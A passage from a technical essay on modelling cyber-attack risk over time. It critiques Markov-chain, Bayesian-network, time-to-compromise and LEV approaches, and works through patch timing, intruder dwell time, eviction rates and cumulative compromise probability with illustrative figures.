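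A patch curve needs two further adjustments before it goes into the model. In Lidestri and Rowe's data, 64% of dated patches came out on or before the day of disclosure, often because the finder had told the vendor privately. The patch-released node should therefore often start at "yes", with the Weibull curve covering only patches released after disclosure. About 2,000 of their flaws had no patch date, so using the curve for every flaw would exaggerate how reliably patches arrive, just as the exploit curve exaggerates how reliably exploits do.

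None of this gives the hazard of patch installation. An organisation can estimate that from its own maintenance records, and it can use a counter if it patches on a fixed schedule.

### A Markov chain that counts steps

Abraham and Nair (2015), in *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics Using Attack Graphs*, put the Pareto curve into a different kind of model, a Markov chain. The Markov assumption still holds, but the attacker is in only one state at a time. Most states represent vulnerabilities, and the goal is an absorbing state, which the attacker never leaves.

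In this model, each transition probability is the flaw's CVSS exploitability score multiplied by F(t), the chance that an exploit exists at the flaw's current age, then divided by the sum of these products for all the flaws the attacker could use next, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities are recalculated for each day as the flaws get older. From each day's probabilities, standard matrix formulas give the expected number of visits to each state and the expected number of steps to the goal, called the expected path length.

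Abraham and Nair's example has four machines behind a firewall that admits only web traffic. The attacker must start at the web server and wants full control of the fourth machine. The network contains six flaws, in Apache, PostgreSQL, Linux, Microsoft Office and two services on the target, with exploitability scores from 3.4 to 10. They project the results over 150 days and simulate 2,000 attacks.

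The division removes information about time from the model. If the attacker has only one way forward, its probability after the division is 1, whether the flaw is trivial or nearly impossible to exploit. With a 1% chance of success each day, the attacker would need 100 days on average, and with a 5% chance, 20 days, but the chain counts one step in both cases. The attacker also can't fail or give up, so the chance of eventually reaching the goal is always 1, as the paper states for chains of this type. Abraham and Nair also report a changing probability of reaching the goal, which is possible only if the chain has another absorbing state. That probability would then describe where attacks end up, not how likely they are.

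Age still slightly affects which route the attacker prefers. If two flaws have equal scores, but one was disclosed yesterday and the other 300 days ago, the chain gives the newer flaw 46% of attacks. That share rises to just under 50% after another 150 days. Patches have no effect because the equation for the daily scores contains only the exploit curve, although the paper presents patch availability as a factor in the model.

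Abraham and Nair report that the expected path length rises over the 150 days, which means that an attacker needs more steps, yet they conclude that the attacker will need "fewer steps (less effort)". In their simulation, the most common path length also rises, from three steps to four over 300 days. They suggest a threshold of 4.86 steps and say that the example network is safe for the next 50 days because the path length stays above it. But the model's steps have no duration, so it can't support a claim about days. A longer average path also doesn't necessarily make a network safer. If a reliable exploit appears for a flaw on a long route, the average path gets longer even though the attacker has gained an option.

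The remedy is to leave out the division and let the attacker stay put. If two exits have daily probabilities of 1% and 5%, the attacker stays put with probability 94%. Each step then represents one day, and a patch that closes one exit makes the attacker wait longer instead of sending them through the other. This model is much closer to a DBN, though a DBN can also represent an attacker who holds several machines at once.

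### Re-scoring a static graph

A more recent approach keeps the Bayesian network and updates its scores. *Vulnerability Assessment Combining CVSS Temporal Metrics and Bayesian Networks* (Perone, Guarino and colleagues, 2025) uses the three temporal factors from CVSS version 3.1, whose values differ slightly from those in the 2008 model. These factors normally change only when an expert revises them, which may take years. In one large database that Santana and colleagues examined, the share of flaws with no exploit rating fell below 90% only once the flaws were about seven years old.

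Perone and colleagues automate the work with a script that gets the base score from the National Vulnerability Database and searches three exploit collections: Metasploit, Exploit Database and Packet Storm. For example, an exploit that Metasploit ranks as excellent or great counts as "high" maturity, and one that Exploit Database lists but hasn't verified counts as "proof of concept". The script keeps the highest level it finds, or "unproven" if it finds no exploit. It takes information about fixes from OpenVAS, a vulnerability scanner. As in the 2008 model, the adjusted score divided by ten is the probability that an attacker compromises a node once they have compromised its parent.

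The case study is a simulated industrial network with 12 flaws. An attacker enters through a firewall and works down through business servers and operator screens to the programmable controllers (PLCs) that run the machinery. The results compare the original scores with the updated ones:

| Event | Base scores | Temporal scores |
|---|---|---|
| PLC 2 compromised | 36.5% | 25.1% |
| PLC 2 compromised, given a remote attacker | 73.0% | 50.1% |
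| PLC 3 compromised, given a bypass of the outer network zone | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| PLC 1 compromised, given full control of the data-logging server | 76.4% | 62.4% |
| PLC 4 compromised, given full control of an operator screen | 98.0% | 89.0% |

The first row is half the second, which implies that the model assumes a 50% chance that an attacker is present. That assumption affects the first row more than all the temporal factors together.

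Perone and colleagues regard the lower figures as more realistic, but they compare the two sets of scores only with each other, not with any record of attacks. The drops come from repeated multiplication. Having no known exploit multiplies a score by 0.91, and four such reductions in a row multiply the result by 0.69, which is almost exactly the drop from 73.0% to 50.1%. A long chain can therefore show a large improvement even though each score changes little. SecScore's exploit factor has the same narrow range, moving only between 0.91 and 1 as a flaw ages.

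An official fix has even less influence, with a factor of 0.95. The script searches only public databases, so the factor is the same whether or not anyone has installed the fix, as in the 2008 model. A 5% reduction is far too small for a machine that has the fix.

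## What happens when a patch arrives after the attacker?

A patch closes a vulnerability but doesn't remove attackers who have already exploited it. In September 2025 Cisco released fixes for two flaws that an attack group had used to break into its firewalls. In April 2026 CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, and its British counterpart published an analysis of Firestarter, a backdoor for these firewalls. According to CyberScoop, Firestarter changes a configuration file that controls which programs run when the firewall starts up. The backdoor survives an upgrade to the fixed software, according to an advisory from Cisco (2026). A firewall patched after the break-in can therefore be fully up to date and still under the group's control.

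Ordinary web servers have the same problem. IntelFusions' *Hackers keep Linux server access after the bug is patched* (2026) describes Microsoft research on GSocket, a free remote-access tool that several groups install after breaking in. GSocket runs independently of the application they exploited, so patching the application doesn't stop it. The server and the attacker both connect outwards to a public relay, so the defender has no attacker's address to block. The number of devices on which Microsoft's software detected GSocket more than quadrupled between March and August 2026.

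An intruder with stolen passwords or keys may not need a backdoor. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed credentials, found that 64% of the valid ones it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). If owners revoke credentials at a constant rate, this implies a revocation hazard of about 0.03% a day. GitGuardian sells a remedy for this problem, and these credentials may never have been stolen, but the figure suggests that an intruder's stolen credentials can keep working for years after a flaw is patched.

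### Separate states for the patch and the intruder

In *A vulnerability life cycle based security modeling and evaluation approach*, Vache, Kaâniche and Nicomette model how a system's security depends on the life cycle of the flaw and the behaviour of attackers and the administrator. The system can be vulnerable, exposed, compromised, patched or secure. Because "patched" and "secure" are different states, the model can represent a system that has been patched but is still not secure.

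Two of the model's four measures matter most here: the cumulative compromise probability, and the point-in-time probability that the system is compromised and nobody has repaired it yet. These are the results for a flaw that an attacker discovers first:

| | Lax administrator | Rigorous administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised at least once by day 10 | 60.6% | 10.2% |
| Highest chance, on any day, of being compromised and not yet repaired | 32% | 4% |

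The gap between the two rows is large. With the lax administrator, the chance that the system is compromised and unrepaired on day 10 can't be more than 32%. So there is at least a 28.6% chance that an attacker has broken in and the administrator has since repaired the system. The second measure no longer counts those cases, although the attacker still has any data they copied.

Vache and colleagues assumed the rates of attack and patching, so the sixfold difference between the two administrators follows from those assumptions and does not measure what careful administration achieves.

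In a DBN, the simplest way to keep the distinction is to give each machine a foothold node beside its patch-installed node. A foothold is an intruder's control of that machine on the way to the goal. The table for this node needs to cover machines the attacker already holds. Here it is for a machine within the attacker's reach, with the 5% daily chance of success used earlier for a flaw with public attack code, and an illustrative 2% daily chance of eviction (removal of the intruder):

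| Foothold yesterday | Patch installed | Probability of a foothold today |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.05 |
| no | yes | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.98 |
| yes | yes | 0.98 |

Suppose the machine starts clean, stays unpatched for ten days and then gets the patch. The chance that an attacker has a foothold is 37% when the patch is installed. After that, only eviction lowers the chance, which falls to 20% a month later. A model that treated every patched machine as safe would give zero on both dates. Patching quickly still matters a great deal, since patching after three days would have reduced the 37% to 14%.

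Evicting the intruder without patching the flaw isn't enough either, because the first row applies again the next day. Stolen credentials need their own node because they make the zero in the second row positive until somebody revokes them. Every machine that accepts the same credentials should share that node, for the same reason that machines with the same flaw should share an exploit node.

The fixed 2% is a simplification, since defenders decide when to evict an intruder based on the evidence they have. *ADAPTD* (2026), a method for defending against long intrusions, uses the defender's current belief about which machines the intruder holds to simulate many ways the attack could continue. It recommends eviction once the average loss from carrying on exceeds a threshold. In a DBN built this way, the eviction hazard would rise after an alert and stay low while the intruder went unnoticed.

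### A race between the intruder and the defender

Once an intruder has a foothold, the outcome depends on whether they reach the goal before defenders evict them. Suppose the intruder reaches the goal at a constant rate of μ per day, and defenders evict at a constant rate of δ per day. To succeed on day t, the intruder has to get there on that day and still be inside. Adding up over all days gives

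P(goal before eviction) = ∫₀^∞ μe^(−μt) × e^(−δt) dt = μ / (μ + δ)

If the two rates are equal, the intruder succeeds half the time.

The usual evidence for δ is dwell time, the time from an intruder's entry to their detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the intrusions that Google's incident-response business investigated in 2025, gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the 2015 median at 146 days. The 2025 median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had obtained jobs.

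With a constant rate, the median equals 0.693 / δ, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A median of 14 days therefore gives δ = 0.0495 per day, or a mean of about 20 days, and a median of 122 days gives δ = 0.0057, or a mean of 176 days. The time an intruder needs to reach the goal is harder to find out, so it is better to try several values:

| Mean time to reach the goal | Success with a median dwell time of 14 days | Success with a median dwell time of 122 days |
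|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 80% | 97% |
| 30 days | 40% | 85% |
| 100 days | 17% | 64% |

The typical intruder in Mandiant's data would achieve a 30-day goal about 40% of the time, and the typical spy about 85%. Mandiant's cases involving the BRICKSTORM backdoor lasted 393 days on average, and at that length an intruder would succeed 93% of the time.

The intruder's chance of success depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If working at half speed also halves the daily chance of eviction, the chance of success stays the same. Working more slowly helps only if it reduces the daily chance of eviction by a larger factor than it reduces speed.

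A different kind of model gives defenders better odds. *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), from the US research organisation CNA, concludes that a successful intruder must be several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defender is at detecting. The results may differ because an intrusion consists of many separate actions, any of which could reveal the intruder. An intruder who needs 1,000 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of detection, finishes undetected only 37% of the time.

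### Why the 40% and 85% are only illustrations

Dwell time ends when somebody detects the intruder, but eviction comes later. If eviction takes another ten days on average, and the intruder keeps working at the same pace until then, the chance of success rises from 40% to 55% in the ordinary case and from 85% to 89% in the espionage case. The delay matters most where detection is quick, because it is then a larger share of the intruder's time inside.

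The data also leave out undetected intrusions, which probably last longer than the rest, so the true eviction rate is lower than the one used in the calculation. The start date of a detected intrusion can also be uncertain. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, and Kutscher (2026) points out in *M-Trends 2026* that this leaves them unable to see how an intruder who stayed nearly 400 days first got in. If investigators have to count from the earliest surviving trace, the recorded dwell time will be too short.

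Attackers who announce themselves also distort the calculation. In 14% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, and 44% of those involving ransomware, the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attacker. Many of those dwell times presumably ended because the attacker had finished, so counting them as detections makes detection look better than it is. If, in the extreme case, every recorded dwell time ended at the goal or at eviction, whichever came first, the rate of 0.0495 would be the sum of μ and δ, and an intruder with a 30-day goal would succeed 67% of the time instead of 40%.

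The quickest evictions are probably missing too, because a company whose own staff throw out an intruder within the hour has little reason to call Mandiant. This selection works in the opposite direction to the other errors. It is hard to know how far it offsets them, though for espionage it seems unlikely to do so fully.

Estimating μ from the average duration of reported successful attacks leads to a similar error. Slow attacks are more likely to end in eviction, so the successful ones are faster than attacks in general. In the 14-day example, intruders who would need 30 days on average if left alone take only 12 days on average when they succeed. Using 12 days in the formula as the mean time to the goal would give a success rate of 63% instead of 40%.

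### Waiting times that aren't geometric

Because of the Markov assumption, a foothold node with only two values, yes and no, gives an intruder the same chance of eviction every day. The length of stay therefore follows a geometric distribution, the daily version of the constant rate δ, and the most likely stay is always the shortest.

Mandiant's figures don't fit this pattern. If all intrusions had one constant hazard and a median of 14 days, only 0.24% would last longer than 122 days, yet half of the espionage cases did. Both figures can be true only if espionage accounts for less than about 0.5% of all cases, but 16% of the attacker groups Mandiant tracked in 2025 were espionage groups. Groups and cases aren't the same thing, but that difference can't explain such a large gap.

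The most likely explanation is that the data mix different kinds of intruder. A DBN can represent this by adding a node for the intruder's type that keeps the same value in every slice. Suppose 80% of intruders are ordinary, with a median dwell time of 14 days, and 20% are spies, with a median of 122 days. The chance of detection is 4.0% on the first day. After 60 days, 78% of the intruders still undetected are spies, and the daily chance of detection has fallen to 1.5%. The mixture's hazard falls over time, even though each type's hazard is constant, because the intruders who are easier to catch tend to be caught first.

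Other waits are more regular than a geometric distribution allows. An attacker usually can't finish a task with several parts on the first day. The standard remedy is to split the wait into stages completed in order, each with its own constant hazard. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) in effect does this for an attacker who knows of a flaw but has no exploit ready. It uses a gamma distribution with a mean of 5.8 days, equivalent to two successive stages averaging 2.9 days each. The chance of finishing within one day is about 5%, compared with 16% for a single stage with the same mean.

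The number of stages can change the result of the race. In this table the mean time to the goal is always 30 days, and the eviction rate is constant as before:

| How the intruder reaches the goal | Success with a median dwell time of 14 days | Success with a median dwell time of 122 days |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | 40% | 85% |
| Two equal stages | 33% | 85% |
| Five equal stages | 27% | 85% |
| Always exactly 30 days | 23% | 84% |

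Against the faster defender, the one-stage figure is too high for an attack with several steps, because it includes too many intruders who finish by luck in the first few days. Against the slower defender, nearly every intruder who needs about a month gets that long, so the shape of the distribution of intrusion times hardly matters. A model based on an attack graph already includes some of these stages, since the intruder has to compromise one machine after another, but a model that reduces the whole intrusion to a single "compromised" node leaves them out.

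Semi-Markov models are more general because the time a variable spends in a state can follow any distribution, including one taken directly from an organisation's incident records. In a DBN with daily slices, this means adding a counter for the number of days since entry and letting the hazard depend on it. But tracking up to 180 days turns a two-valued foothold node into one with 181 values, while three stages need only four values. Stages or intruder types are therefore the better choice unless the data on dwell time are good enough to show that they fit badly, which is rare.

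### Comparison with time-to-compromise models

An older line of research asks how long an attacker would need to break into a machine, and leaves eviction out. McQueen and colleagues, at the Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, developed their model for an industrial control system. It distinguishes three situations:

- the attacker already has an exploit that works on one of the machine's flaws, and needs one day on average;
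- the machine has known flaws but the attacker has no exploit ready, and each flaw they try takes 5.8 days on average;
- nothing the attacker knows about will work, so they have to wait for a new flaw, or find one.

The chance that the attacker has an exploit ready is 1 − e^(−vm/k), where v is the number of flaws on the machine, m is the number of exploits the attacker has, and k is the number of known flaws, which was 9,447 at the time. The model gives an expert 450 exploits and assumes an expert can write a working exploit for any known flaw. The most exposed machine had 19 usable flaws, so an expert had a 60% chance of having an exploit ready, and the expected time was 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5.8, or 2.9 days.

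Security improvements removed 8 of the 19 flaws but raised the expected time only to 3.8 days. Removing all 19 would have raised it to 21 days, which is half the average gap of 30.42 days between new flaws plus 5.8 days to get an exploit. For a beginner, the expected time is 13.2 days with no flaws removed, 15.2 days with 8 removed and 92 days with all 19 removed. Almost all of the benefit comes from removing the last few flaws, which a simple count of remaining flaws would not show.

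McQueen and colleagues acknowledge that they set the number of exploits at each skill level largely by assumption, used one expert's judgment of 20 flaws to decide which attackers could exploit which flaws, and didn't validate the resulting times. They also say they treat machines as independent even when the machines share a flaw. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* later revised the measure to correct its mathematical shortcomings.

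Other researchers extended the idea from one machine to a network. *A Unified Framework for Measuring a Network's Mean Time-to-Compromise* (Nzoukou, Wang and colleagues, 2013) proposes a common framework for doing so. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* divides the network into zones and models the attacker's route through them with Markov chains. *A Model-Based Time-to-Compromise Estimator to Assess the Security Posture of Vulnerable Networks* also accounts for attackers' skill, undisclosed flaws and dependencies between machines.

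The mean time an attacker takes to reach the goal is easy to explain and compare across designs, but it can mislead when some attackers never reach it. *VulnGym* (2026), a simulator for testing patching strategies against imitations of two real hacking groups, finds that the attacker takes more days to reach the goal as the defender's effort increases. It recommends reading the number of days together with the share of attackers who reach the goal at all.

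Time-to-compromise figures can still supply the rate μ for a step in a DBN. Suppose an expert has a foothold on one machine and wants to take a second, and that defenders evict intruders after 20 days on average. If both rates are constant and the second machine has the original 19 flaws, the expert takes it before eviction with probability 20 / (20 + 2.9), or 87%. With 11 flaws the probability is 84%, and with none it is 49%. Patching the first machine now would not dislodge the expert, but fully patching the second would still prevent more than a third of the break-ins there.

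## How is the risk over a whole period calculated?

The cumulative compromise probability must include cases where defenders have since evicted the intruder, so the model needs a lasting record that an attacker has reached the goal.

A DBN can calculate the risk over a whole period with one more yes-or-no node in each slice, which records whether the attacker has reached the goal so far. Its value is "yes" if the attacker reaches the goal that day or if the value was "yes" the day before. "Yes" is therefore an absorbing state, and its probability in the slice for day T is the cumulative compromise probability by day T.

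Engineers who study equipment failures use the same technique. In *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs*, Bouissou, Khan and colleagues (2020) calculate the chance that a nuclear plant's emergency power supply fails before a deadline. They make the failed states absorbing by removing every exit from them, then calculate the chance of being in one of those states at the deadline. Madan, Goševa-Popstojanova and colleagues (2004) apply the technique to computer intrusions in *A method for modeling and quantifying the security attributes of intrusion tolerant systems*. They first calculate the system's long-run availability with repairs included. They then make the failed states absorbing to calculate the mean time to the first security failure.

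The two versions are easy to mix up. Abraham and Nair call the attacker's goal an absorbing state, but also write that the attacker stays there until the security team removes them. If removal is possible, the state isn't absorbing. A DBN avoids the conflict by using separate nodes for "controls the server today" and "has controlled it at some point".

### The formula

Let h_t be the hazard of reaching the goal on day t. To get through T days, the system has to survive day 1, then day 2 given that it survived day 1, and so on. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of no compromise at all, and subtracting from 1 gives

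P(goal reached by day T) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T) = 1 − ∏(1 − h_t)

The formula is exact for any pattern of dependence between days, because each hazard h_t is already conditional on what happened before. The multiplication assumes independence only if a modeller replaces h_t with a probability that ignores the earlier days.

For an attack with several steps, the model has to compute h_t because it isn't known in advance. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a suitable procedure in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)*. At each time step, the procedure moves forward only the probability that has not yet reached the goal, then adds whatever arrives there to a running total.

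Suppose an attacker outside the network has a 5% chance each day of taking a file server. Once on the file server, they have a 10% chance each day of taking the database, which is the goal, and a 20% chance of being evicted. Otherwise they stay where they are.

| Day | Outside | On the file server | Goal reached so far | Hazard that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.00% | 5.00% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 91.25% | 8.25% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
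| 3 | 88.34% | 10.34% | 1.32% | 0.83% |
| 4 | 85.99% | 11.65% | 2.36% | 1.05% |

The chance of each step stays the same, but the hazard starts at zero because the attacker must compromise the file server first. It then climbs until it levels off at about 1.5% a day. Using 1.5% from the first day would overstate the risk over a short period but make little difference over a long one.

### Why daily figures can't be added or multiplied

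Point-in-time probabilities can't replace the hazards in this formula. Suppose an intruder copies a server's data as soon as they get in. The server is unpatched for ten days, and on each of those days an attacker who isn't already inside has a 5% chance of getting in. An administrator then installs the patch, which leaves a 0.5% daily chance of getting in through other routes. Each day, defenders have a 10% chance of evicting an intruder.

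| Day | An intruder controls the server that day | Somebody has copied the data by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 40% |
| 20 | 12% | 43% |
| 40 | 6% | 48% |

The daily risk falls by about four-fifths after the patch, while the cumulative risk keeps rising. A defender who looked only at the daily risk for day 40 would see 6%, even though the chance that the server has already lost its data is roughly 50%.

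The 40 daily figures add up to 5.05, which is the expected number of days on which an intruder controls the server. This sum may be useful if the harm grows with each day of access, as it does with eavesdropping, but it is not the probability that an intruder controls the server at some point during the 40 days.

Multiplying is less obviously wrong because the result stays below 1. Multiplying the 40 daily probabilities that the server is clean and subtracting the product from 1 gives 99.6%, about twice the correct 48%. The result is too high because the calculation treats each day of an intruder's ten-day stay as a separate chance of a break-in.

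The eviction rate has no effect on the last column, because the theft happens on the day of entry. If the intruder needed a week to copy the data, faster eviction would lower both columns.

### Unknowns that last

The hazard can also fall when nothing about the system changes. Suppose a defender puts the risk of compromise at 0.1% a day. This could mean that every system like theirs faces a 0.1% hazard. Or it could mean that there is a 20% chance that a capable attacker is targeting them, with a hazard of 0.5% a day, and an 80% chance that nobody capable is. The average on the first day is 0.1% either way, but the totals separate:

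| Period | 0.1% a day for everyone | 20% chance of an attacker with 0.5% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 days | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| 540 days | 41.7% | 18.7% |

In the last column the total can never pass 20%, however long the period, because in four cases out of five there is no attacker to succeed. Each day without a compromise is also evidence that the capable attacker is absent, since a present one would have had another chance to get in. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the attacker exists after 100 days without a compromise is

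0.2 × 0.995¹⁰⁰ / (0.2 × 0.995¹⁰⁰ + 0.8) = 0.13

so the hazard has fallen from 0.1% to 0.066% a day. After 540 days without a compromise, the chance that the attacker exists is below 2%, and the hazard is 0.008%.

The daily chance of detecting a mixed group of ordinary intruders and spies falls for the same reason. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe this effect in populations such as people released from prison, whose rate of return to crime could decline with time even if no individual changed. The same arithmetic applies to a single network, although the mixture there comes from the defender's uncertainty about which situation they are in rather than from a population.

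As with the intruder's type, a DBN represents this with a node that keeps its value. If the modeller gives each slice a fresh 20% chance instead, the evidence from the quiet days doesn't carry over and the model returns the 41.7%. The true figure may lie in between, because attackers gain and lose interest. Redrawing the 20% chance once, halfway through the 540 days, gives a total of 27%, and redrawing it every 90 days gives 36%. How long an attacker's interest lasts can therefore matter as much as how capable they are, and data on it is harder to find.

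Milder uncertainty about the daily hazard changes the total risk less. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.15% a day, the total over 540 days is 39.6%, close to the 41.7% for a known hazard of 0.1%. The large gap in the table comes from the possibility that there is no capable attacker.

Defenders can misapply this reasoning to their own quiet months, because a month without alerts may still include a compromise. Suppose they notice half of all compromises immediately and never notice the rest. After 100 days without an alert, the chance that a capable attacker exists is 17% instead of 13%, and there is a 4% chance that one has already succeeded.

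### Flaws that nobody has disclosed yet

A forecast based on today's vulnerability scan leaves out flaws disclosed later. This hardly matters over a few days, but over 18 months those flaws can add more risk than everything in the scan.

The same gap appears in *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit at least one flaw of a given type in the next 30 days. It multiplies the chances that each flaw will not be exploited and subtracts the result from 1. It gives unpublished flaws a zero chance of exploitation, so any that are published and exploited within those 30 days add nothing to the estimate.

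One remedy is to treat future flaws as random arrivals. In every slice there is a small chance that a new flaw appears on a machine, and the flaw then goes through its own life cycle until somebody installs the patch. If flaws arrive at a constant average rate of λ per day, independently of one another, and each has a probability q of leading to compromise before the patch is installed, then

P(compromise through a future flaw by day T) = 1 − e^(−λqT)

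This slightly overcounts flaws that arrive in the last few days of the period, which have less time to do damage.

Say a machine stays unpatched for seven days after each disclosure, with a hazard of 0.35% a day, equivalent to 10% over 30 days. Then q is 2.4%. If today's scan finds one such flaw, the forecasts are:

| Period | Today's flaw only | Plus one new flaw every 30 days | Plus two new flaws every 30 days |
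|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 2.4% | 10% | 17% |
| 540 days | 2.4% | 37% | 59% |

The risk forecast from the scan stops growing after a week, when the administrator installs the patch. Because the forecast covers only one flaw, it is accurate for that flaw but far too low for the machine as a whole.

With constant rates, arrivals of new flaws have the same effect as a steady background hazard of λq, here about 0.08% a day, which a modeller could add to the table for the attack step. Modelling arrivals explicitly is better when several machines run the same software, because one new flaw then exposes all of them on the same day.

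A constant hazard of 0.35% a day understates the risk from the flaws attackers want most. In February 2026 US officials warned of a flaw in BeyondTrust software, CVE-2026-1731, that an AI research agent had found. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. A seven-day patching schedule would have left time for all six groups to exploit the flaw.

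The model needs a separate arrival process for zero-days, which Google Threat Intelligence Group defines as flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public. The exposure window for these flaws opens when an attacker has a working exploit, and the defender can't close it by patching until a fix exists. Google's analysts say their count may not include all zero-day exploitation, so an arrival rate based on it is probably too low.

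The arrival rate is hard to predict even for public flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams forecast a median of about 59,400 new entries for the year in the main public list of flaws, with a 90% interval from about 30,000 to 118,000. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported that the forecast was revised to roughly 66,000 mid-year. The count had passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026). That is still inside the original interval, but a model that treated the median as a known rate would have badly underestimated the count.

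Most of those flaws will never matter to a given defender, so λ should count only flaws that are in software the defender runs and that an attacker can reach. Exploited flaws are also far rarer than disclosed ones. Greig reports that Google counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. Next year's rate is another lasting unknown, so the model can give it a node that keeps the same value in every slice.

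### The NIST metric for likely exploited vulnerabilities

In May 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Mell and Spring's proposal for a cumulative figure for individual flaws. It combines successive forecasts from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), each of which covers 30 days. The result, called LEV for "likely exploited vulnerabilities", is the probability that somebody has observed exploitation of the flaw at some point since its first score:

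LEV ≥ 1 − ∏(1 − EPSS_i × w_i / 30)

Here EPSS_i is the score on the first day of window i, and w_i is the window's length in days, which is 30 for every window except possibly the last. The 0.70 for the WordPress plug-in flaw is a LEV value. A second version, LEV2, uses every day's score, divided by 30. It reacts faster when scores change but takes about 30 times as long to compute.

Mell and Spring derive the formula from the same chain of conditional probabilities as the general one. They then replace the hazard in each window, which is conditional on no earlier exploitation, with the published score, and this step introduces the independence assumption. EPSS's designers left past exploitation out of its inputs because they found that including it made the system repeat known attacks instead of predicting new ones. The score is therefore the same whether or not attackers have used the flaw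 before.

Mell and Spring argue that this makes the result a lower bound. A flaw that attackers have already exploited is more likely to be exploited again, for instance because they have a working tool, so its score is too low. But the formula needs the hazard for flaws that nobody has exploited yet. If the scores are accurate on average over both kinds of flaw but too low for the exploited ones, they must be too high for the others, and LEV will overestimate.

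The error could be large. If 1,000 flaws each score 0.05 in all 20 windows and attackers exploit exactly 50 of them in every window, the scores are right on average. The formula gives each flaw a 64% chance of having been exploited at least once by the end, which is correct if the 50 are a new random selection each time. If they are the same 50 every time, only 5% of the flaws are ever exploited. Real flaws are presumably somewhere between. EPSS's documentation recommends the scores for flaws without evidence of exploitation, and if the scores are accurate for that group, LEV is about right. Even then, the reason Mell and Spring give for calling it a lower bound doesn't hold, though missing early scores do push it down.

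The LEV totals may be too high. Adding up LEV over all published flaws implies that attackers had exploited at least 14.6% of them by January 2025, whereas a 2020 study by Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues found about 5%. For flaws published since March 2023, which have scores only from the most accurate version of EPSS then available, the LEV figure is 1.5%. Mell and Spring attribute the high total partly to errors in older scores. Counting persistent attacks as new ones would also raise the total, especially for old flaws with many windows.

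Mell and Spring acknowledge that the formula could amplify small errors if it wrongly assumes independence, and that EPSS scores might be consistently too high. They say the margin of error is unknown, because testing LEV would require public data on when attackers first exploited each flaw, and on many flaws that nobody exploited. The US government's catalogue of known exploited flaws can't supply those dates because, as *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out, it records when a flaw was added, not when exploitation began. Mell and Spring also checked how much of that catalogue LEV would cover. Even a list of every flaw with a LEV above 0.1 covered no more than 60% of it, because so many flaws have low scores that attackers still exploit many of them.

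LEV has further limits as a measure of the risk to one network. It covers past exploitation attempts anywhere in the world, including failed ones. To extend it over the next 18 months, a modeller would have to predict the scores that EPSS will publish in that time, and undisclosed flaws have no scores. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) nevertheless uses LEV as the probability of exposure in a Bayesian network. For a flaw in solar power equipment with a severity score of 9.1, the latest EPSS score was 0.0041 and the LEV was 0.0476. The LEV is the chance that somebody has already tried to exploit the flaw somewhere, but the owner of one solar installation would need to know the chance that an attacker will succeed there during the forecast period.

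## Where do the rates come from, and how quickly do they change?

Most of the daily rates so far have been illustrative. To replace them, a modeller needs to know how often new flaws arrive, what share of them attackers exploit, how soon exploitation starts, how long vendors take to release patches and how long owners take to install them. Published figures exist for all five, but they measure time from different starting events, and most of them cover only flaws that attackers have already exploited.

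### New flaws, and the share that attackers use

The most convenient arrival rate is the number of exploited flaws an organisation has to fix on its own machines each year. Verizon's 2026 breach report covers more than 13,000 organisations, and CyberScoop reports that the median number of flaws they had to patch from CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws rose from 11. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* gives the increase as roughly 50%, which would make the new median about 16 a year, or about one every three weeks.

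This rate is for a whole organisation, so it is probably too high for the machines on the routes to one goal. But the catalogue lists only flaws that CISA knows have been exploited, so some exploited flaws are missing.

Worldwide counts are rising faster. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed flaws with CVSS scores of 7 or more that were confirmed as exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Some of that increase may come from better detection.

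The share of flaws that attackers ever exploit is much less certain. In the first eight months of 2026, Google counted an average of about 18 exploited flaws a month, out of roughly 10,000 disclosed each month, or about 0.2%. That is too low as a lifetime figure, because attackers will exploit some of those flaws later and Google doesn't see every attack. In a 2020 study, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues put the share near 5%, 25 times as high.

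The share of flaws that attackers exploit has to match the arrival rate used in the model. If the model counts all 10,000 flaws a month, it needs a share such as 0.2%. If it counts only the 16 a year from CISA's catalogue, the share is 1, because attackers have exploited every flaw on that list. Applying 0.2% to those 16 would discount them twice and reduce the estimated risk to almost zero.

### What a negative time-to-exploit means

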